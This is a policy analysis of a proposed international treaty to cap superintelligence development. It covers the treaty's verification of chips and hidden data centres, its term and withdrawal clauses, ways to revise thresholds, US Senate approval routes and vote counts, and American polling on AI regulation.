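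The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. It cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that pace, in a little over four years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁴ operations using only 10²², which 16 chips could perform in a week. The US Senate took about as long to vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention after the United States signed it. The draft bans work on more efficient general-purpose training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited research.

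American courts might not accept a ban on publishing. The draft's main precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used that law to try to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A senator who supported the rest of the draft could still oppose the ban on free-speech grounds.

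States outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines for making them. If sanctions failed to stop a state from building superintelligence, members could sabotage or bomb its facilities, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. These "protective actions" may also target a member that breaks the rules. As worded, the clause would therefore commit the United States to accepting a Chinese strike on an American data centre if the strike was necessary and proportionate. The treaty's council would review the strike only afterwards. The drafters acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats unstated, but they think stating this one would make it a better deterrent. They may be right, but a treaty with this clause seems unlikely to win the 67 votes it would need in the US Senate.

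### What inspectors could find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three tasks: watching the chips that governments have declared, keeping track of new ones, and finding hidden ones. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the effort had gone into watching declared chips.

Inspectors could monitor declared chips with existing methods, though companies would lose some privacy. They would work on site, using tamper-proof cameras and meters for power and network traffic, and could rerun samples of the declared work to check that the results matched. If doubts remained, they could have the power cut off. Security features built into the chips may eventually allow remote checks, but by the draft treaty's estimate, robust versions are two to five years away.

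Checking what people do with existing models is harder. In August 2025, the drafters judged that the models that existed then could not do much to advance AI research. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the leading companies' research, so inspectors would also have to examine how companies use their models. The drafters did not know how difficult that would be.

Tracking new chips is easier because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten say a secret factory for leading AI chips is not feasible today.

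Hidden chips are the weak point in checking compliance. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look out of place on a small building. One researcher's image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a test sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would escape detection if its owner hid it.

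Sales records help, but they leave a large gap. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Their estimate of the smallest detectable site is based on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

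A research ban would be the hardest limit to verify. The draft proposes interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. This might work for the technical staff at the top AI companies, whose number the draft estimates at roughly 5,000. But the drafters acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

### Undetected violations

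How much a hidden site matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above anything from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Using the draft treaty's assumptions about chip speed, a hidden site would take roughly this long to reach each limit:

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
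| 10,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 months |

A limit of 10²⁷ is much easier to police than one of 10²⁴, because only a very large site could break it in a reasonable time. Sites that satellites would probably miss could break the lower limit. But breaking the lower limit does less harm, since the resulting model would be about as large as many that already exist. Supporters of the test ban similarly argued that any explosion small enough to hide would be too small to matter. The argument works for AI as long as dangerous systems need far more computing than the limit allows, and if the research ban failed, that margin would shrink by two thirds every year.

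A sceptical legislator would still have good objections. Nobody can prove that a rival has no secret data centre when a million chips may be missing. The draft lets members request inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, but the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. The inspected country must also approve the individual inspectors.

The history of nuclear inspections gives reasons for both confidence and doubt about verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest systems for checking nuclear agreements. But an earlier system concentrated on the sites that governments had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting. Governments tightened the rules afterwards, and Baker concludes that they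 should start with a limited system for AI that they can strengthen quickly. Tightening the rules after failures worked for nuclear weapons because outsiders discovered the secret programmes, or governments abandoned them, before anyone had a bomb. If a single secret AI project could be decisive, governments might not be able to correct the system after missing one.

Supporters can fairly reply that without a treaty, a rival would not need to hide anything. They can also say that a secret project on the scale of today's largest data centres would probably be discovered, but they cannot say the same of a site with a thousand chips. If a treaty depends on finding such sites, legislators who approve it must accept a risk that nobody can measure.

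### START's fifteen years

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, was a demanding treaty with an end date. Article XVII (U.S. Department of State, *START Treaty*) set a term of 15 years unless a later agreement replaced the treaty. The two sides had to meet at least a year before it expired to consider an extension, and could extend it by five years at a time, as often as they both agreed.

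Either side could also withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it had to say what those events were. Under the 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, as published by Outlook India, either side could leave on three months' notice without giving a reason. That treaty expressly kept START in force.

START took effect in December 1994 and expired in December 2009 because the two governments chose to negotiate a successor, New START, instead of extending it. New START kept many of START's methods, including a shared database and on-site inspections. But it was "not simply an extension of START", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), and it needed a new Senate vote. It took effect in February 2011, so for 14 months neither side had a right to inspect the other's weapons.

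New START was to last ten years, with an option to extend it once by up to five. Presidents Biden and Putin extended it by the full five years in 2021. The Senate did not vote on the extension because it had approved that option with the rest of the treaty in 2010. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Fixed terms therefore helped to get nuclear limits approved, but twice left a period with no treaty in force. Nuclear arsenals change slowly enough that a 14-month gap did little harm, but AI companies could train several generations of models in that time.

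### Permanent or temporary

The draft superintelligence treaty has no end date. Its authors argue that nobody knows how long researchers will need to learn to control superintelligence, and that it could take decades. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but think it might end too soon. Resuming development too early could be irreversible, whereas a ban that lasted too long would mostly delay the benefits.

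A fixed end date also lets companies prepare for the limit to end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper from July 2026, Lennart Finke warns that developers who expected the limit to lapse would use the remaining time to get ready, and would know exactly when to lobby against renewal. They might restart with more chips than they had when the treaty began. Something similar happened after the naval powers agreed in Washington in 1922 to limit their warships. Japan gave notice in 1934, the limits ended for everyone two years later, and a building race followed.

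Supporters of a temporary limit can answer that delay also harms people, such as patients who die before a delayed medicine arrives. A permanent ban would also require legislators to settle a question on which experts disagree. Deibel argued about the test ban that senators rarely feel certain enough to make a permanent commitment. With a temporary limit, they can vote for time to learn more. A treaty with no end date may not last either. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

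The draft's withdrawal clause would not reassure a hesitant senator. It uses START's words about extraordinary events but requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, the country could still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. The clause protects everyone else from a country that leaves to race ahead, but it would also require the United States to dismantle much of its own AI industry if it wanted to leave.

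Negotiators can also ask for less by limiting only part of an activity. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions, partly because monitors could not reliably detect them, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The nuclear powers kept testing underground for decades. A cap on only the largest AI training runs could similarly let development continue because, as Finke points out, better data and algorithms would keep improving the models below the cap.

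For a first treaty, a fixed term is probably the better choice, because a permanent ban would protect nobody if the Senate rejected it. Members can also make a temporary treaty permanent once they trust it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Negotiators could make a rush at the end of the term less dangerous by borrowing the draft superintelligence treaty's power to cap annual chip production, which would stop companies from stockpiling chips.

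### Ways for a limit to end

Finke asks how governments should decide when to relax a cap on training, assuming that the NATO countries and China have signed but some less advanced countries have not. None of the existing treaties in the survey specifies the conditions that would end it. Finke rates seven possible conditions on four criteria. In order of importance, these are accuracy (how well a condition tracks whether the danger has passed), sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

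| How the limit would end | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
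| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members agree later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they show why the choice is difficult. A date is easy to verify, but reaching it doesn't show that AI has become safe. Legislators would care more about progress in safety, but someone has to decide when there has been enough. Finke suggests that a panel of experts could do this, perhaps by setting specific tests. One might require a capable system that well-paid testers could not trick into giving harmful answers. Paid testers may miss weaknesses, however. In a 2025 trial, no hired tester defeated a system on all ten tasks, but several members of the public did so within five days of an open challenge. Companies would also have a strong motive to pass the tests without making their systems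 any safer.

A limit that lapsed after a period without AI incidents would have a different weakness, because anyone who wanted to extend it could cause an incident.

Finke recommends combining several of these methods. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end. A member could withdraw on four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about that long, so members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started to build one.

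A cap that expires unless the members agree to extend it is much easier to approve than a permanent ban, but a government that wanted the cap to end would only have to refuse every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. A treaty could instead continue the cap until the members agreed to lift it. A single government could then keep the cap in place for good, so legislators would have approved something close to a permanent ban. A compromise would be to extend the cap automatically for only one extra term.

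The treaty must also specify who approves renewal. If the US Senate had to approve every new term by two thirds, 34 senators could end the treaty each time. A limit meant to last 25 years in five-year terms would need four renewals. If each had an 80 percent chance of passing, the chance of all four passing would be only 41 percent. Leaving renewal to the president, as New START did, makes the treaty more likely to last but gives legislators less control. Senators would probably accept this for one or two extensions of a stated length, but not for an unlimited number.

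### Revising thresholds with legislators' consent

Even a five-year treaty would need its thresholds lowered during its term. If research continued at the pace the draft treaty cites, a threshold would have to fall to a tenth of its original level after about two years, and to less than a two-hundredth after five, to exclude the same systems. Negotiators cannot ask every legislature to approve changes that often.

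Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could also amend the treaty by consensus, without further ratification. The United States could block any permanent change as long as it sat on the council, but its member would answer to the president. A president could agree with China to raise the training limit a thousandfold or drop the research ban without a vote by the Senate, which had approved the original terms.

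START let a joint commission agree on additional measures to make the treaty work better, but amendments had to go through the same approval process as the treaty itself. A similar rule for AI would let a technical body update inspection methods and definitions of chips. Changing a training threshold would still require the full approval process, because lowering it from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations affects which companies may train their models and is plainly more than a technical detail.

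The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more useful precedent. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, and the new schedule binds all of them without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The US Senate approved this arrangement by 83 votes to none in 1988. Senators knew which chemicals the members could restrict further by vote, and that the strictest possible limit was a ban.

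Negotiators could give an AI treaty a similar range. The legislature might approve a limit of 10²⁴ operations and allow the technical body to lower it as far as 10²² without a new vote. At the pace of progress the draft cites, that range would last a little over four years, so a five-year term would need a slightly wider range or a research ban that slowed progress. Legislators could then set a new range at each renewal. They would still have to accept at the outset that the limit could become a hundred times stricter, and companies planning expensive data centres would lobby hard against that.

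Raising the limit needs separate treatment, because the senators who worry about it are mostly those who voted for the treaty because they wanted to prevent a catastrophe. The Senate could make its consent conditional on the American council member voting against any increase that Congress had not approved. Like the Senate's conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention, this one would not need other countries' approval. Because the council decides by consensus, the American vote alone would block the increase. China might object that this gave Congress a veto over a joint decision, and could demand something in return.

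Congress would also have to write the range into American law. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce decisions about pesticide exemptions that the Montreal Protocol's members had made after ratification, because it regarded them as political commitments rather than law. An AI company could make the same argument against a lower threshold. A statute that required a US agency to apply any new threshold within the approved range would make the threshold much harder to challenge.

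## Choosing the approval route and assembling the votes

An American president can bring an AI agreement into effect by four routes. The routes differ in how many members of Congress must approve the agreement and what it can then require of American companies.

| Route | Legal basis | Votes needed | How a later president can leave | AI terms it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Article II of the Constitution | Two thirds of senators present | By giving the notice the treaty requires | Binding limits on training, military systems included, with foreign inspections |
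| Agreement approved by Congress | Congress's power to make laws, joined to the president's power over diplomacy | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | By giving notice, though the statute stays until Congress repeals it | The same limits, with the rules for companies in the same bill |
| Executive agreement | The president's own powers, or an existing statute | None | By giving notice | Incident reports, shared test results, joint research |
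| Political commitment | None needed | None | At once | Warning channels, promises of human control, voluntary pauses |

The Constitution describes only the treaty route for approving international agreements, but Congress has also approved major agreements through ordinary legislation, including NAFTA and, in 1972, a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers. In a 1996 opinion, the Justice Department concluded that Congress can even authorise an agreement that substantially changes American obligations under an existing treaty, "including an arms control treaty". That is the executive branch's view of its own options, and courts have mostly avoided the question.

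A simple majority is rarely enough to pass a bill in the Senate, because the rules let a minority prolong debate until 60 senators vote to end it. An earlier law had removed this obstacle for NAFTA by guaranteeing a prompt yes-or-no vote. Congress could pass a similar law for AI agreements, but opponents could use the 60-vote rule against that law too.

The best argument for seeking approval from both houses of Congress is that an AI limit would need a statute anyway. A treaty can oblige the United States to stop large training runs, but prosecutors and inspectors need a law before they can act against a company. Congress did not pass the law that opened American chemical plants to inspectors until October 1998, about 18 months after the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress could approve an AI agreement and set the rules for companies in a single bill. But many senators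 are protective of the two-thirds rule for treaties, and some who might have supported a treaty would oppose a bill that seemed designed to bypass them.

Presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, though Congress can try to prevent this. In December 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds Senate vote or an act of Congress, but no court has tested the law. A similar restriction on leaving an AI agreement would reassure foreign partners but alarm the senators who want an easy exit.

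### Whether an AI limit is an arms limit

A law dating from 1961, now 22 U.S.C. 2573(b), forbids any action that would oblige the United States to limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner" unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress passes "further affirmative legislation". The president therefore cannot accept such limits by executive agreement alone, but can seek either a treaty or legislation. The Senate, however, has several times declared when approving arms treaties that it expected later limits to come as treaties too.

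The law does not mention software, so whether it covers an AI agreement depends on the agreement's terms. It does not cover a political commitment, which is not legally binding, and it probably does not cover a binding promise to exchange incident reports. It would clearly cover a binding ban on certain autonomous weapons. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches does restrict the armed forces, but American policy already requires this, so few lawyers would call the restriction militarily significant.

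A general cap on training is the hard case. A president could argue that it regulates an industry, since a commercial chatbot is not an armament. But the armed forces buy models from the same companies, so a cap that covered everyone would limit what the Pentagon could have in five years. Negotiators could avoid the statute by exempting military projects, but that would ruin the agreement because each side would expect the other to move its largest training runs to an army laboratory.

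A determined president might also claim to be acting on constitutional authority alone, since the statute restricts only actions under "this chapter or any other Act". A lawsuit challenging this would be hard to bring, but Congress could refuse funding. A drafter should assume that a binding cap on frontier AI needs a vote.

### What the Iran deal gained and lost

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama treated the deal as a political commitment. Congress had passed a law in May giving itself a period in which to vote to disapprove the deal. Obama could veto a disapproval, so he needed the support of only 34 senators, whereas a treaty would have needed 67.

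In September, 42 Democrats prevented the Senate from voting on disapproval. The other 58 senators, including four Democrats, wanted to hold the vote. If the deal had been a treaty, it would have fallen about 25 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

By avoiding the treaty route, Obama got an agreement that worked within six months. Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges for enriching uranium and shipped almost all its enriched uranium abroad. But the next president could revoke the deal at once, as 47 Republican senators had told Iran's leaders in an open letter in March 2015. Trump did so in May 2018 by restoring the sanctions. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year, then broke them one after another, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

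Iranian leaders knew from the beginning that the American promise might last only until the next election. A partner that expects this will avoid steps it cannot reverse, so China would have little reason to dismantle a chip factory on such terms. Supporters of the Iran deal can fairly reply that a treaty was never available, and that three and a half years of limits were better than none. They can also fairly point out that Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the Senate had approved by 93 votes to 5.

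The Iran deal is also a poor model for an AI cap because most of its restrictions applied to Iran. The United States had to lift sanctions, many of which the law already let the president waive. Under an AI cap, the United States would restrict its own companies, and no existing law clearly lets a president forbid a training run.

### Approval in China, Britain, France and the European Union

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 members, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve less important ones. The committee almost never defeats a government proposal, so the party leadership and the ministries in effect decide beforehand. Ratification can still be delayed indefinitely. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and has not ratified it.

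British governments have the easiest task. Under a 2010 law, they must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and may ratify it without a vote if neither house objects. If the House of Commons objects, the minister must explain why the treaty should go ahead and wait another 21 sitting days, and the Commons can repeat its objection. The House of Lords cannot block a treaty. But Parliament would have to pass a separate act before an AI treaty could bind companies in Britain.

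France requires an act of parliament for treaties that create international organisations, commit public money or change existing law, and a serious AI treaty would do at least one of these. Deputies vote yes or no and cannot amend the text. If the Constitutional Council finds that a treaty conflicts with the constitution, France must amend the constitution before ratifying. A treaty that creates a supranational licensing body might well require such an amendment. The president can also put a treaty to a referendum, but voters may reject it, as they rejected the proposed European constitution in 2005.

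Member governments conclude agreements for the European Union in the Council, usually by a qualified majority (55 percent of the states, representing 65 percent of the population). The European Parliament must also consent on most subjects where it helps make the law. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, so an AI treaty that touched it would probably have to be a "mixed" agreement, which every member state must ratify as well. The EU and Canada signed a mixed trade agreement in 2016, and several national parliaments had not approved it nine years later.

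### How New START passed

New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty with Russia, is the most recent large arms treaty the Senate has approved. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Its supporters took, in order, most of the steps that Clinton's officials had neglected with the test ban.

Consultation with senators on New START began before there was a treaty text. In November 2009 Jon Kyl, who had organised the defeat of the test ban, travelled to the talks in Geneva with a Democratic colleague, Dianne Feinstein, and American negotiators kept a group of senators from both parties informed. The negotiators could also build on START's inspection methods. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and found that successful arms treaties had usually taken years to prepare, so that diplomats had definitions and inspection methods ready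 when politics allowed a deal.

The administration also learned early what the treaty's opponents wanted. In December 2009, four months before Obama signed the treaty, all 40 Republican senators and one independent said in a public letter that they could not support it without a serious programme to modernise American nuclear weapons. Forty-one senators were enough to defeat the treaty. The letter showed the administration how many votes depended on modernisation, and Clinton's officials had nothing like it in 1999. In 2010 Vice President Biden, a former chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, spent months calling senators one by one.

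To win votes for New START, Obama proposed in May 2010 to spend $80 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain the nuclear warheads, and in November he raised this to about $85 billion. The directors of the three weapons laboratories, whose predecessors had sounded doubtful during the 1999 test ban debate, then wrote to the committee that they were very pleased with the plan. Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger, whose opposition had hurt the test ban, backed New START.

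The committee held a dozen hearings and approved the treaty in September by 14 votes to 4. Three Republicans voted for it, and the resolution of consent drew on a draft by one of them, Richard Lugar. Conditions and letters addressed the remaining concerns. Obama promised in writing to go ahead with missile defences in Europe, and wrote separately about the laboratories to the senators who controlled the budget. Democrats defeated every amendment to the treaty itself, because Russia would have had to agree to any change, but accepted several amendments to the resolution.

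On 22 December 2010 the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. All 58 members of the Democratic caucus and 13 Republicans voted yes. Three Republicans were absent, so the treaty needed 65 votes and had six to spare. Kyl voted no, although he had done the most to obtain the money, but the money allowed others to say that the arsenal was safe.

The date of the vote mattered as much as the concessions. After the November elections, the Democratic caucus was due to shrink to 53 in January, and three of the 13 Republican supporters were also leaving. A month later, the treaty would have had 63 supporters, four short of the two-thirds needed in a full Senate. Kyl had argued in November for delaying the vote.

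New START was easier to get approved than any AI cap would be. It continued limits the Senate had accepted before, and the president, the armed forces and the laboratories all wanted it. Winning the votes of 13 Republican senators still took eight months and $85 billion.

### The Senate from January 2027

Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, including two held by senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Altimari and Lesniewski (2026) give the same figure in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*. Republicans will have the other 44.

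| What the supporters need | Republican votes if all 56 Democrats agree | If five Democrats refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty, all senators present: 67 | 11 | 16 |
| Treaty, three Republicans absent, as in 2010: 65 | 9 | 14 |
| Bill under the usual rules: 60 | 4 | 9 |
| Bill with a guaranteed vote: 51 | None | None |

If the full Senate votes, a treaty needs eleven Republican votes, which is a quarter of the Republicans. Just under a third of Republican senators voted for New START in 2010, but only four of 55 voted for the test ban in 1999. A treaty therefore needs Republican support closer to the 2010 level, and at most two of the 13 Republicans who voted yes that year will still be in the Senate.

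The clearest support for an agreement comes from Democrats. On 23 September 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 other Democrats wrote to Trump, asking him to seek a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use frontier AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their demand for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The letter did not specify a treaty, and asking a president to negotiate is much easier than voting for the result. Still, Van Hollen has influence. In late November, an Economist/YouGov poll (2026) asked Americans whether they would prefer him or Charles Schumer as majority leader.

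Seventeen is also less than a third of the Democratic caucus, and other members have been warier. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut told Semafor in May that talks with China would probably lead to the theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim of New Jersey, a former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. Chris Coons of Delaware sponsored a resolution with the Republican Tom Cotton on keeping American dominance in AI, and said the country's safety depends on winning the race (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). Schumer wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, but China might demand that Trump relax those controls in return for a deal.

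Several Republicans have broken with Trump's dismissal of the danger as a "hoax", though mostly on domestic policy. Josh Hawley of Missouri has a bill with Blumenthal to have the Energy Department test advanced AI (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). John Kennedy of Louisiana tried and failed to pass an AI "kill switch" bill by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Todd Young of Indiana pressed the White House for more oversight (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, 2026). Only James Lankford of Oklahoma has spoken for an international deal, telling Semafor that talks should aim for "some kind of international agreement". None of the four has endorsed a cap, and even if all of them did, a treaty would need seven more Republicans.

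Senator Jim Banks of Indiana has set out the Republican position most useful to a drafter. In a May 2026 letter, published in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he accepts that nobody may yet know how to keep superintelligence under control. But he rejects arms-control agreements with China, arguing that China breaks its promises and that AI is harder to monitor than missiles. His test for a policy is whether the United States should adopt it alone, for its own security, "even if we knew the PRC may cheat". If so, he considers it worth asking China to do the same.

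Protecting models from theft, testing them before release and reporting dangerous incidents would all pass that test. A training cap would fail, because a country that obeyed the cap while its rival cheated would lose its lead. The chemical weapons treaty would have passed, because the United States had already decided to destroy its stockpile. If enough Republicans share Banks's view, the natural first agreement is one containing measures Congress has already imposed at home. But Congress had not imposed these measures by the autumn of 2026, and Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

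Any treaty that reaches the current Senate will almost certainly be Trump's, because the Senate's two-year session ends 17 days before his term does. He would first have to want one, and in September he was still claiming that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. If he changed his mind, Republican senators would find it much harder to call the treaty a surrender, and 11 of them could quickly support it. Democratic votes would then be in doubt. If he gave up chip controls for a weak promise from Xi, he could lose Blumenthal, Coons and Schumer at once.

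Following the New START sequence, the negotiators could invite Banks, Young and Hawley to follow the talks before a text exists, and ask Republicans privately what they would need in return for their support. Side commitments would require more care than in 2010. Modernisation did not weaken New START because new missiles replaced old ones under the same ceiling. The equivalent for AI, public money for more American data centres, would make it quicker to break out of a training cap. Money for cyber defence, government testing or the intelligence agencies that would look for hidden Chinese sites would address the same security concerns without that effect. The vote should come in 2027 if possible, before the 2028 presidential campaign, because the first attempt to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention collapsed during a presidential campaign.

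### Who could vouch for an AI treaty

Nobody in AI has all three of the qualities that led senators to rely on the directors of the weapons laboratories, who ran the programmes, worked for the government, and would have to operate under the treaty.

Company leaders know the systems best, and several have called for a slowdown. But they have a commercial interest in the terms, and could be asking for rules that hurt rivals more than their own companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in these leaders. Their testimony would help most if it went against their own interests, for instance if they told senators that their companies could accept inspectors.

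The government also tests some models before release, under a voluntary scheme. The difficulty here is with Democrats, five of whom complained in August that the standards were opaque and the administration's responses haphazard, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). An agency cannot reassure the Senate if half the senators think it serves the president.

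The weapons laboratories are probably the best candidates. They belong to the Energy Department, so the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could give them a formal role in judging whether AI might escape control, and both parties are used to hearing from them. They also have secure buildings and long experience of checking nuclear agreements. But they would still depend on companies for access to the models, and the 1999 hearings suggest that directors with budgets to defend may stress the difficulties. Intelligence agencies would have to judge separately whether China could hide a violation.

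Technical advice must come early, whoever gives it. The National Academies answered the technical objections to the test ban three years after the vote. Congress could commission a study of AI verification during the negotiations and include a few respected sceptics on the panel.

### Broad support, uncertain intensity

Americans have favoured AI rules for some time. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if development slowed. Early in 2026, 65 percent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. By October, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent too slowly, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep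 AI under human control.

The size of the majority depends on how the question is worded. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, from a group that campaigns for regulation, asked likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways and found support ranging from 59 to 78 percent. Support for stopping AI varies even more. When pollsters described a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, 68 percent of voters supported it (Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026)). When Quinnipiac offered several choices, 30 percent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The gap suggests that many people who back a pause would accept a weaker measure.

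These figures measure how many people agree, but senators worry more about how strongly voters care. The test ban was also popular, and the Senate still rejected it. The issues voters put first indicate how strongly they care. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters in the midterm elections named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported in October that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities.

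AI is no longer as remote from voters as nuclear testing was in 1999. Candidates fought over data centres in major races, and a Minnesota truck driver told reporters for the AP-NORC poll that he feared for his job. But voters angry about job losses or high electricity bills want protection from them, and a senator can offer that without voting for a treaty with China.

Party differences matter more for the 11 votes. About three quarters of Democrats think AI is moving too fast, but only about half of Republicans do, and Republicans care more about competing with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April that most voters preferred stricter rules even if they might weaken the American lead. That is encouraging for a treaty's supporters, but the question was about American rules, not Chinese inspections on American soil. It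 would be more useful to give Republican primary voters the arguments for and against a specific treaty, then ask what they think of it and whether they would vote against a senator who supported it.

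## Entry into force and fallback arrangements

Even if 67 senators approved an AI treaty, it would bind nobody until enough other states had ratified it. Negotiators decide in advance how many states must ratify and whether any particular states must be among them. They also need a plan in case too few do.

### The test ban's 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. By September 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but the treaty still lacked ratifications from nine of the 44.

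| Position in 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel |
| Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The Council also lists Indonesia as not having ratified, but the UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty* includes it among the 35 listed states that have.

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association. It is still a signatory, so it must not act against the treaty's purpose. The withdrawal shows that a treaty can lose ratifications during a long wait to enter into force.

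The negotiators chose such a demanding rule because several governments, including some with nuclear weapons, refused to be bound unless eight states joined: the five acknowledged nuclear powers, plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Other governments would not accept a list of only those eight, or one that looked arbitrary. *ANNEX 1 TO THE TREATY*, a commentary on the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, explains how the negotiators satisfied both groups. They listed every state that had a nuclear power or research reactor, had taken part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament (the Geneva body negotiating the treaty), and was a member of the Conference on 18 June 1996. The Conference had decided to admit Israel only the day before.

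Some participants warned in 1996 that this rule would endanger the treaty, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international physicians' group. India saw the rule as an attempt to force it to join and blocked the text in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus. Australia then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

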